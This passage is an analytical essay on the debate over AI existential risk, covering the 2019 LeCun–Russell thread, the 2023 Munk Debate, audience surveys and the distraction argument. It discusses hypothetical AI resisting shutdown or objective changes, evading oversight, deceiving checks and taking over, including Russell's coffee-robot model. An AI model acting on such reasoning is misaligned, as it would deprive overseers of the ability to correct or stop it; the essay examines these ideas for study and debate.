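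They said they changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the most aggressive version of the authors' own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They concluded that AI is ahead of schedule, but one could also conclude that a model that missed so badly shouldn't be trusted with the next forecast.

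On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, largely held to the "normal technology" position. They still expected AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, and reported that expert reviewers had rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. They also criticised people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

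Both sides now treat AI's ability to do AI research as the evidence that matters, but they measure it differently. One side measures how much faster a company moves with AI's help, and the other measures whether AI can do open-ended research by itself. AI could speed up a laboratory by 70% and still write bad papers on its own, so neither result refutes the other. In their joint text, the two sides had promised to work on shared measures that would distinguish the two futures, and they most need one for AI's research ability.

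They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks wrong, at least if mathematics counts as science, because AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

### "Views vary widely"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the same dispute for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, published in February, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The Australian Department of Industry notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

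Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, according to the report. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises their views as ranging from implausible to likely enough to matter. Computer Weekly writes that the report finds current systems can't yet cause loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to say when or how they might.

This is accurate, and a sceptic and a pessimist could both agree with it. But "vary widely" could describe a split between 0.12% and 20% or one between 20% and 60%, and those two splits would call for very different policies. A minister also couldn't learn from it how many experts hold each view, or why.

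The report is more useful on what loss of control would require. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. These overlap heavily with the abilities in Blake and Yael's crux, so people who disagree about the probability arrived at nearly the same list of things to test for, through very different processes.

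### What opponents get if they don't agree

Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked researchers who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Researchers rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned when it held and when their opponent's did. These are participants' own accounts, so they may make the method look slightly better than it is.

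Working through a disagreement together can also reveal agreement about what to do. The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance called for the same policy response because both were "too damn high". Other sceptics may disagree, but governments might not need the two camps to settle on one probability before acting.

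People who write down in advance what would change their minds will find it harder to change their criteria later. The joint text lets outsiders see exactly which forecast *AI 2027* dropped and ask whether one report from METR justified dropping it. If evaluators still haven't found those dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask Yael whether her estimate has fallen to 19.4%.

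## Public debates between AI scientists and their effect on audiences

Opponents in a public debate have one evening to win over an audience, while those in an adversarial collaboration spend weeks trying to understand each other. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued in Toronto that AI is an existential threat. Their opponents were Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute. Afterwards 64% of voters agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, but they lost because the debate was judged by the change in votes and their share had fallen.

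LeCun and Bengio had already argued about the danger of AI in a 2019 Facebook thread, where no one voted on a winner. The thread shows what they disagree about more clearly than a debate with a vote does.

### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

The thread began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American by LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. As a counterexample, they cited female orangutans, which are clever but don't seek dominance. They also argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, whereas AI did not evolve and will have whatever goals people give it. Finally, they argued that fear of an AI takeover distracts from other risks of AI.

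LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves what they wrote. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that the article left out the main worry, instrumental convergence. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown even without an instinct to do so, because it can't make money while it is off.

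Stuart Russell turned this into a piece of mathematics. He described a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent picks the actions that earn it the most reward on average. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Call the reward 1, and let *p* be the chance that the person interferes. The robot can expect

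- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button

Pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero. The robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct.

This refutes the article's main inference, that a machine with no built-in drive to dominate would have no reason to harm people. But Russell assumed that pressing the button carries no penalty and always works, and Zador objected to this assumption. A real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. If *q* is the chance that an attack backfires and the coffee never arrives, pressing the button has an expected reward of 1 − *q*, which is better than not pressing it only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Zador thought *q* would almost never be that small.

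Russell didn't address the point about retaliation. He compared Zador to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador replied that the killer robot was a solution but not a natural one, like offering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4.

Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could leave people alone and put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

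Russell had shown that a harmless goal *can* make harming people the best plan, and Zador was arguing about how often it would. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, later wrote that nobody in the thread realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that an AI learns to seek it. Comparing *p* and *q* also shows a weakness in Zador's reply. Retaliation deters a robot that people can defeat, so *q* shrinks as the robot gets more powerful, and his defence is weakest for the most powerful robots, which worry people most.

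### LeCun's five safeguards

LeCun answered that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This is a different claim from the article's. The article said that a machine wouldn't want to take over, and LeCun was now saying that people would stop it from wanting to. He gave five reasons, and the others answered only some of them:

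| LeCun's reason | What the others replied |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no more reason to protect itself | Nobody took this up |
| Only very stupid people would leave safeguards out of the objective | Russell said people leave them out all the time. Richard Mallah said there are too many caveats to list, and strong commercial reasons to sell AI before it is safe |
| Designers can add new terms to the objective when problems appear | Bengio said that AI cleverer than people might foil the attempt |
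| Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, as people are to viruses | Nobody took this up |
| A specialised machine will always beat a rogue general one with similar computing power | Russell called this terrifying. Bengio guessed at his reason: the defending machines would have weapons and could have the wrong goals too |

The point about the coffee arriving is right for a single errand, but it doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market AI, which could always make more money.

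Russell's argument also applies to adding new terms to the objective, which sounds like the most practical safeguard. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can expect to fetch less if somebody rewrites that objective, so it has the same reason to prevent a rewrite as to prevent being switched off. Bengio came close to saying this, but nobody in the thread said it outright.

LeCun also suggested using powerful AI to set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to judge what another produces. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a network against a judge that never changes doesn't work. This exchange was unusual because two experts on neural networks were arguing about how those networks behave rather than about what companies or governments will do.

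### The argument over Facebook

Francesca Rossi, a researcher on AI ethics, asked why anyone would build a machine that didn't share our values. Russell answered that the standard way to build AI is to fix an objective and optimise it, and that the objective is often wrong. One of his examples was social media software that maximised clicks.

LeCun wrote in reply that his employer, Facebook, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He presented this as a normal case of people noticing a bad objective and correcting it. Russell said it proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

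Both sides were right about the Facebook example. It counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would make this mistake, since Facebook's engineers weren't stupid, but it supports his claim that people fix such mistakes. However, Facebook's software had no way to resist the change, so the example doesn't show whether people could correct an AI that could resist.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which many people call an existential threat but nobody designed. LeCun had undermined the claim himself a little earlier, when he wrote that society's occasional failure to control corporations and governments was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

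Near the end of the debate, LeCun listed what he thought both sides accepted: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives, must correct them when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to do this through training. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and that people somehow can't modify.

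The participants clearly stated their disagreement only near the end of the thread. Bengio replied that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. The recorded thread ends without an answer from LeCun.

Bengio had earlier suggested another explanation, that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. If so, they disagreed less about AI than about how much risk is acceptable. Neither side confirmed this, and no one else gave a probability.

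In 2019, LeCun complained that the whole discussion was premature, writing that essentially no AI system was autonomous and comparing the debate to arguing about "the sex of angels". His complaint is much weaker now that AI agents do long tasks by themselves. But these agents don't fit Russell's model neatly either, since they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue rewards.

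### The Munk Debate

In 2019 Bengio acted mostly as a referee and thought it reasonable to expect that people would solve the problem. By 2023 he was debating against LeCun. The Hub (2023) interviewed all four speakers just before the debate, and Bengio said that recent advances in AI had changed his mind about the danger.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion for 22 June as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Each speaker made a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. These were their main arguments, as they gave them to The Hub:

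- **Tegmark** described three routes to disaster. An AI could pursue goals that conflict with ours, a malicious person could tell an obedient AI to kill people, or companies and armies that hand decisions to AI could outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything.
- **Bengio** said that once many people can use AI smarter than humans, somebody will almost certainly misuse it, on purpose or by accident. He also appealed to instrumental convergence.
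- **LeCun** called safety an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. People will build AI gradually, test it while it is still less intelligent than they are, and give it no desire to dominate. If bad people have powerful AI, the more numerous good people will have better AI.
- **Mitchell** said that today's systems want nothing and have no agency, and that society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock. She thought the press exaggerated what AI could do. As an example, she gave the story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. In fact a person had suggested the idea and done all the typing.

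LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. The table of positions in Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) shows that LeCun expected superhuman AI and trusted people to control it, while Mitchell thought AI would stay below the human level for a long time. If LeCun is wrong about control and Mitchell is wrong about timing, the motion stands. But a voter could reject it by accepting either argument, so having two separate defences helped their side.

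The debaters disagreed most sharply over whether people would stop developing AI if it proved dangerous. LeCun said they wouldn't build it, and pointed to nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers took seriously in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. Tegmark said researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, and that companies had done both. Tegmark's examples are more relevant because they concern AI and the companies that ignored the warnings had a lot to gain.

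The Hub also asked all four which of the other side's arguments they took most seriously. Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors, though she doubted that AI would give them uniquely destructive powers. LeCun said that if people could reach human-level intelligence by making chatbots like ChatGPT bigger, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't think that was possible. He had a safer design in mind, but nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". Tegmark and Bengio didn't name an opposing argument and instead talked about what might reduce the risk.

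LeCun bet that the large language models behind chatbots would disappear within five years. He has until 2028, but they still dominate the field. Tegmark said many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one, and those people were wrong.

Von Wendt's table at first misreported Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10–50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was a probability of superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop.

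### How 36% of the vote won

Munk Debates polls its audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. Before this debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterward, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Most of the audience still agreed with the motion, but LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, won by gaining three percentage points.

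A change this small says very little about who argued better. The side that starts behind has an advantage under this rule, because it has more opponents to convert. Suppose each side persuaded exactly 10% of the people who disagreed with it at the start:

- 10% of 67 is 6.7 points moving to LeCun and Mitchell
- 10% of 33 is 3.3 points moving to Bengio and Tegmark

If the two sides had been equally persuasive, we would expect support for the motion to fall by 3.4 points, to about 64%, which is consistent with the result.

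According to von Wendt, the voting system in the hall seems to have broken down, so people voted afterwards by email, and nobody knows how many did. He first saw a result of 61% to 39%, and a commenter later reported the corrected figures. The three-point shift could have come entirely from differences in who replied. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the sceptics and 44% of the worried people answered the email, the second vote would still have been 64% to 36%.

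Munk Debates (2023) announced the following week that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That confuses the net change with the share of people who switched sides. Even if the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched. At the upper end, the entire 33% who first opposed the motion would have come to support it, while 36% of the audience would have gone from supporting it to opposing it. That is very unlikely but consistent with the totals. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds.

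A yes-or-no vote also does not measure changes in how worried people are. Someone whose estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction fell from 50% to 5% during the debate might vote yes both times, because they still consider 5% a threat. Another person might consider 5% too low to count and vote no. The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote about it the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. He added in the subtitle that we could still face some bad outcomes, a qualification his vote could not record.

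### Talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought all four speakers had confused the question. He identified five ways they talked past each other.

LeCun said there was no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An onlooker can say that fire rarely destroys a whole city, but the fire chief has to treat it as a serious danger, because the chief's work is the reason it rarely happens. One reader objected that LeCun was more like a fire chief who thinks the job is easy. This comparison is fairer to LeCun, who had a design in mind, and it makes the disagreement about how hard the problem is, as it was at the end of the 2019 thread.

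The speakers also kept drifting to when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes pointed out that an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be an existential threat today. He is right about the word "threat", but Mitchell could reasonably reply that astronomers can see an asteroid coming. She told The Hub that nobody could possibly say what AI will be like in 500 years.

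Byrnes's third complaint was that both sides chose arguments partly to influence who seemed sensible. Von Wendt, who also sided with Bengio and Tegmark, unintentionally showed how debates encourage this. He speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate. He suggested pairing Bengio next time with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, which might win votes but wouldn't tell the audience anything about AI.

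The most damaging confusion was between whether there is a risk and what governments should do about it. All four speakers and the moderator moved from the first question to the second, apparently without noticing. Byrnes considered AI a very big existential risk but was weakly against a proposed ban on training very large models, just as he thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. A voter who found Tegmark's account of the danger convincing might still have voted against the motion only because they disliked his call for a pause.

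The two questions overlap somewhat in this case. LeCun's claim that people won't build unsafe AI is partly a prediction about regulation, so the size of the risk depends on what governments do. But the speakers could still have said which question they were answering.

Finally, Byrnes complained that Mitchell kept returning to the distraction argument, which assumes that the risk is negligible and so can't be used to show that it is.

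Byrnes also proposed questions on which he thought the disagreements depended. For LeCun, the main question was whether LeCun's design for safe AI would work. Byrnes thought it would produce AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. For Mitchell, the main question was whether anyone can be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away.

Another crux was the meaning of "common sense". Mitchell argued that a truly superintelligent machine would understand what people really want. She had said much the same in a 2021 podcast debate with Russell. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that a good part of that debate was about the meaning of "intelligence". Byrnes replied that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, as intelligent sociopaths show. This reply is strong because, even if Mitchell defines intelligence to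 include caring, people will still have to worry about very capable machines that don't meet her definition.

Byrnes and von Wendt both write as people worried about AI risk, and others judged the debate differently. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction. A commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio's position anyway, mostly because the commenter already knew and agreed with the sceptics' points.

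### An evening with one speaker

That commenter's experience suggests that people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before. A small study from Harvard points the same way.

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, using the 89 people whose answers they could match from before and after the event.

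The audience answered the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a large change, but most people's answers stayed the same:

| How much people said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
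| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone (including one person who knew nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

As in the AI Impacts survey, a few changed answers near the middle can move the median a lot. Here the median rose by one answer range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints of those ranges, 50% and 70%. The mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, better describes the change.

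Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little changed their answer, and all nine raised it. If moves up and down had been equally likely, the probability of all nine going up would be 1 in 512.

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. Two people are far too few to show this. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's arguments, and hearing an argument again isn't new evidence. So the fact that no expert raised their estimate doesn't show that they thought the arguments were weak.

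The experts and newcomers also started with similar estimates. If learning about the subject steadily made people more worried, the experts should have started with higher ones. Perhaps the effect of a talk like this wears off, or people later come across good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk about human extinction may also be unusually worried to begin with.

The audience was unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. The talk might have had a larger effect, or none, on a less worried audience.

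Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and co-wrote the study with the event's moderator. They were open about the study's limits. The polling was anonymous, but people may still have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and it didn't poll people again a month later. People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so anyone Soares had just persuaded might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

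The counterarguments came from a moderator, not from an opponent who believed them. In Toronto, where LeCun and Mitchell could respond, opinion moved slightly the other way. The two events are too different to compare strictly, but an hour with only one advocate is likely to move people towards that advocate's view.

The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They probably had, but hearing mostly one side of a dispute for an hour is a poor reason to become more confident.

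## The distraction argument and other reasons given for dismissing the warnings

In the Munk debate, Melanie Mitchell repeatedly argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Other critics have made this distraction argument in more detail.

### The case against talking about extinction

The most careful version of the distraction argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity, and that some research on this is worthwhile. But they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a widely signed statement had just proposed.

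They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so one dramatic danger can crowd out duller ones such as mass surveillance or the effect of AI on workers. Rules designed for a future superintelligence may also be poorly suited to present problems. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue AI, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

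AI ethics researchers also object that the distraction hurts some people more than others. A 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell had co-written. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar case for poorer countries, citing Kenya, where misinformation had done damage before language models arrived.

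The argument needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes them from present harms, and not from something else.
3. The loss to work on present harms outweighs the gain to work on extinction.

Nobody disputes that attention is limited, but the second premise doesn't follow from that. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that alarm about one danger of AI may make people more interested in all of them. Suppose ministers spend 100 hours a year on AI's present harms, then start spending 30 on extinction. If their total for AI stays at 100 hours, present harms lose 30. If the alarm raises the total to 150, present harms gain 20, and the extra hours come from farming or transport. (Richards and colleagues also worry about losses outside AI, to climate change for instance, and this objection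 survives even if AI ethics gains.)

### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the second premise. Between February and June 2024, the researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

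Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how big their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
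| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger June study found no similar fall, and its result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. People thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

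This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least for the first few minutes afterward. Häggström cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first come across AI safety concerns gave *more* support to tackling problems in AI ethics.

But Hoes and Gilardi's ratings only test whether talk of extinction displaces readers' concern about other dangers. They don't show whether it displaces news stories, grants and laws, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. A reader can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a foundation has limited money to give, and an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software.

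### Grants and laws

The evidence that institutions have been distracted is weaker. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms and found few. Searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown, and AI ethics organisations still received funding. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

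Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think that SB 1047, though vetoed, still steered American debate towards speculative threats. That is possible, since legislators can't recover the time they spend on a bill that fails. A House of Lords committee seems to have avoided this shift. It warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks and child abuse material, while accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

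Swoboda and colleagues fairly conclude that the distraction claim lacks empirical support, but they haven't shown that it is false. Attention to AI ethics grew after ChatGPT came out, but so did attention to everything about AI, and attention to ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They use similar reasoning against their opponents, arguing that ChatGPT probably caused both the rise in AI investment and the rise in fears of extinction.

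### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

Whether it is worth diverting attention from present harms depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any diversion is too much, but if it is 5%, a fairly large one could be worth it. Byrnes's complaint that Mitchell assumed the risk was negligible doesn't apply to Richards and colleagues, who spend much of their essay arguing separately that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. People who repeat only the point about distraction leave out the argument about likelihood that it depends on.

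Richards and colleagues also write that prioritising existential risk may weaken work on known risks, and that "the converse is not true". If attention is finite, the converse should be true as well. Their best defence is that work on today's problems, such as AI that manipulates people, would also help against a superintelligence. But research on existential risk can also help with today's problems, and they themselves expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to bring immediate benefits.

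People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes all the attention. He replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a list of objections and replies from July 2024, that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers. He says he would understand the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophic AI risks are impossible. That asks too much, since a possible risk can still be too small to deserve a minister's time. He is more convincing when he says that people worried about catastrophe and their critics both want public oversight of AI and should join forces. They would still have to settle some conflicts, such as whether companies should release their models openly.

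### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct two arguments against worrying about superintelligence in particular. One starts from human frailty, by which they mean ordinary failings such as carelessness, bias and selfishness:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
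3. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Much of this is sensible. A government that put unreliable AI in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions of people without any superintelligence, and preventing that would require a wiser government.

But the conclusion doesn't follow. Preventing a mistake usually requires knowing which mistake to look for, and telling an engineer to be careful won't help her spot an AI that behaves well only during tests. Studying the takeover scenarios may therefore be part of reducing the failings.

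The first step also has a problem. Suppose several researchers each publish a result that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. If none of them showed any failing, AI can be a threat without human failings. If their lack of coordination counts as a failing, so does the cause of nearly any technological disaster, and "reduce human failings" is no longer useful advice.

People may also be unable to fix their failings in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that the leading experts on at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

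### Can people stop it along the way?

The other argument grants that superintelligence might come and might have bad goals, but holds that people would get several chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

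Richards and colleagues argue in more detail that AI would have good reason to keep people alive, because it depends on them for power, chips and cables. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build because robotics advances more slowly than software. Each big step toward it would give people a chance to reconsider.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because such an AI could make money on the markets, hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. A less capable AI might fail at any of these tasks, and even a superintelligence would need time to build something like a power station.

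An AI that needs people could still disobey them, just as a factory owner who needs workers may still treat them badly. AI's dependence on people is a decent argument that it wouldn't kill everyone early on, but it does little to show that people would stay in charge, which also matters for existential risk.

The risk also depends on whether the checkpoints would fail independently. Suppose each of five checkpoints stops the danger half the time. The chance that all five fail is about 3% (0.5⁵) if they are independent, but 50% if one ability, such as deceiving people, defeats them all together. Richards and colleagues treat manipulation as a problem to tackle with training and software, as companies do with phishing emails. That would help against a weak AI, but the argument is about a very strong one.

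The best checkpoint is the one Pinker proposes, before anyone builds a dangerous system. People would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because new abilities have surprised developers and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. One refusal doesn't prove that companies would refuse when the danger was plainer. Still, a chance to stop is no reason to expect that people will stop, and they are more likely to do so if somebody has warned them.

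### Accusations about motives

Critics often say that the warnings are hype, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful and worth investing in. They also accuse the industry of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Another criticism is that safety researchers need a danger to study.

Having a motive to make an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Russell's calculation about the coffee robot would give the same result if he stood to profit from it. But motive matters a good deal when listeners have to take a statement on trust, such as an employee's account of what a secret model can do, or a probability given without reasons. If an executive would call his product dangerously powerful whether or not he believed it, his saying so is no evidence that it is, just as a follower who would agree with a guru regardless adds no evidence for what the guru said.

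In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) applies a similar rule. He thinks institutions should filter out attacks on the motives of people who warn them, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of extinction "a magician's sleight of hand" that helps technology firms. Even if such talk does help them, the editors would still have to show that the danger is small.

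The hype theory is also doubtful as an account of how companies generally behave. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy firms played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. But *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, an article in The Conversation, says that such fears have led to investment rather than caution, and that most big technology firms have cut their responsible AI teams. Cutting those teams while warning of disaster gives outsiders a reason to distrust a company's promises, but not a reason to think the disaster unlikely.

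The same rule covers the sceptics. Bengio says that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead. One author of the Noema essay is a Google vice president, and LeCun was working for Facebook when he wrote that fear of AI was misplaced. None of this affects the point about power stations and chips, which anyone can check. Nor does the charge fit every critic, since the authors of the reply that DAIR published wanted more regulation of AI companies. (Swoboda and colleagues have an interest of their own to declare. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.)

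Accusing opponents of bad motives can also make people careless with evidence. Häggström complains that when Gebru and Émile Torres attacked the ideology behind AI safety, they quoted Hinton as ranking the threat from superhuman AI above bias and discrimination but cut his last 14 words. In those words, he said that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people must confront them urgently.

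### "Science fiction"

Many people dismiss the risk because it sounds like a science fiction film. Häggström replies that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, and so would smartphones in 1980. Like Dafoe and Russell's story about Rutherford, these examples don't show how often strange-sounding predictions come true.

A better version of the complaint is that most predictions that sound absurd turn out to be wrong, so a listener who has heard nothing else is right to start with a low probability. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a forum post, calls this reasoning extremely strong, although its author still finds the arguments for the risk at least as good. MIRI, the institute that Soares now heads, has a good answer, which is that appearances matter much less once someone has heard the arguments.

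A warning's resemblance to fiction, like a motive, affects how much we should trust people's impressions. Stories make a danger easy to picture, and people may mistake that for likelihood. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned that vivid tales of artificial general intelligence are easy to talk about but don't necessarily show where the greatest risk lies. Films can also mislead sceptics, because someone who has seen many bad ones about robots may find the subject silly before hearing any argument.

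### Could anything count against the warnings?

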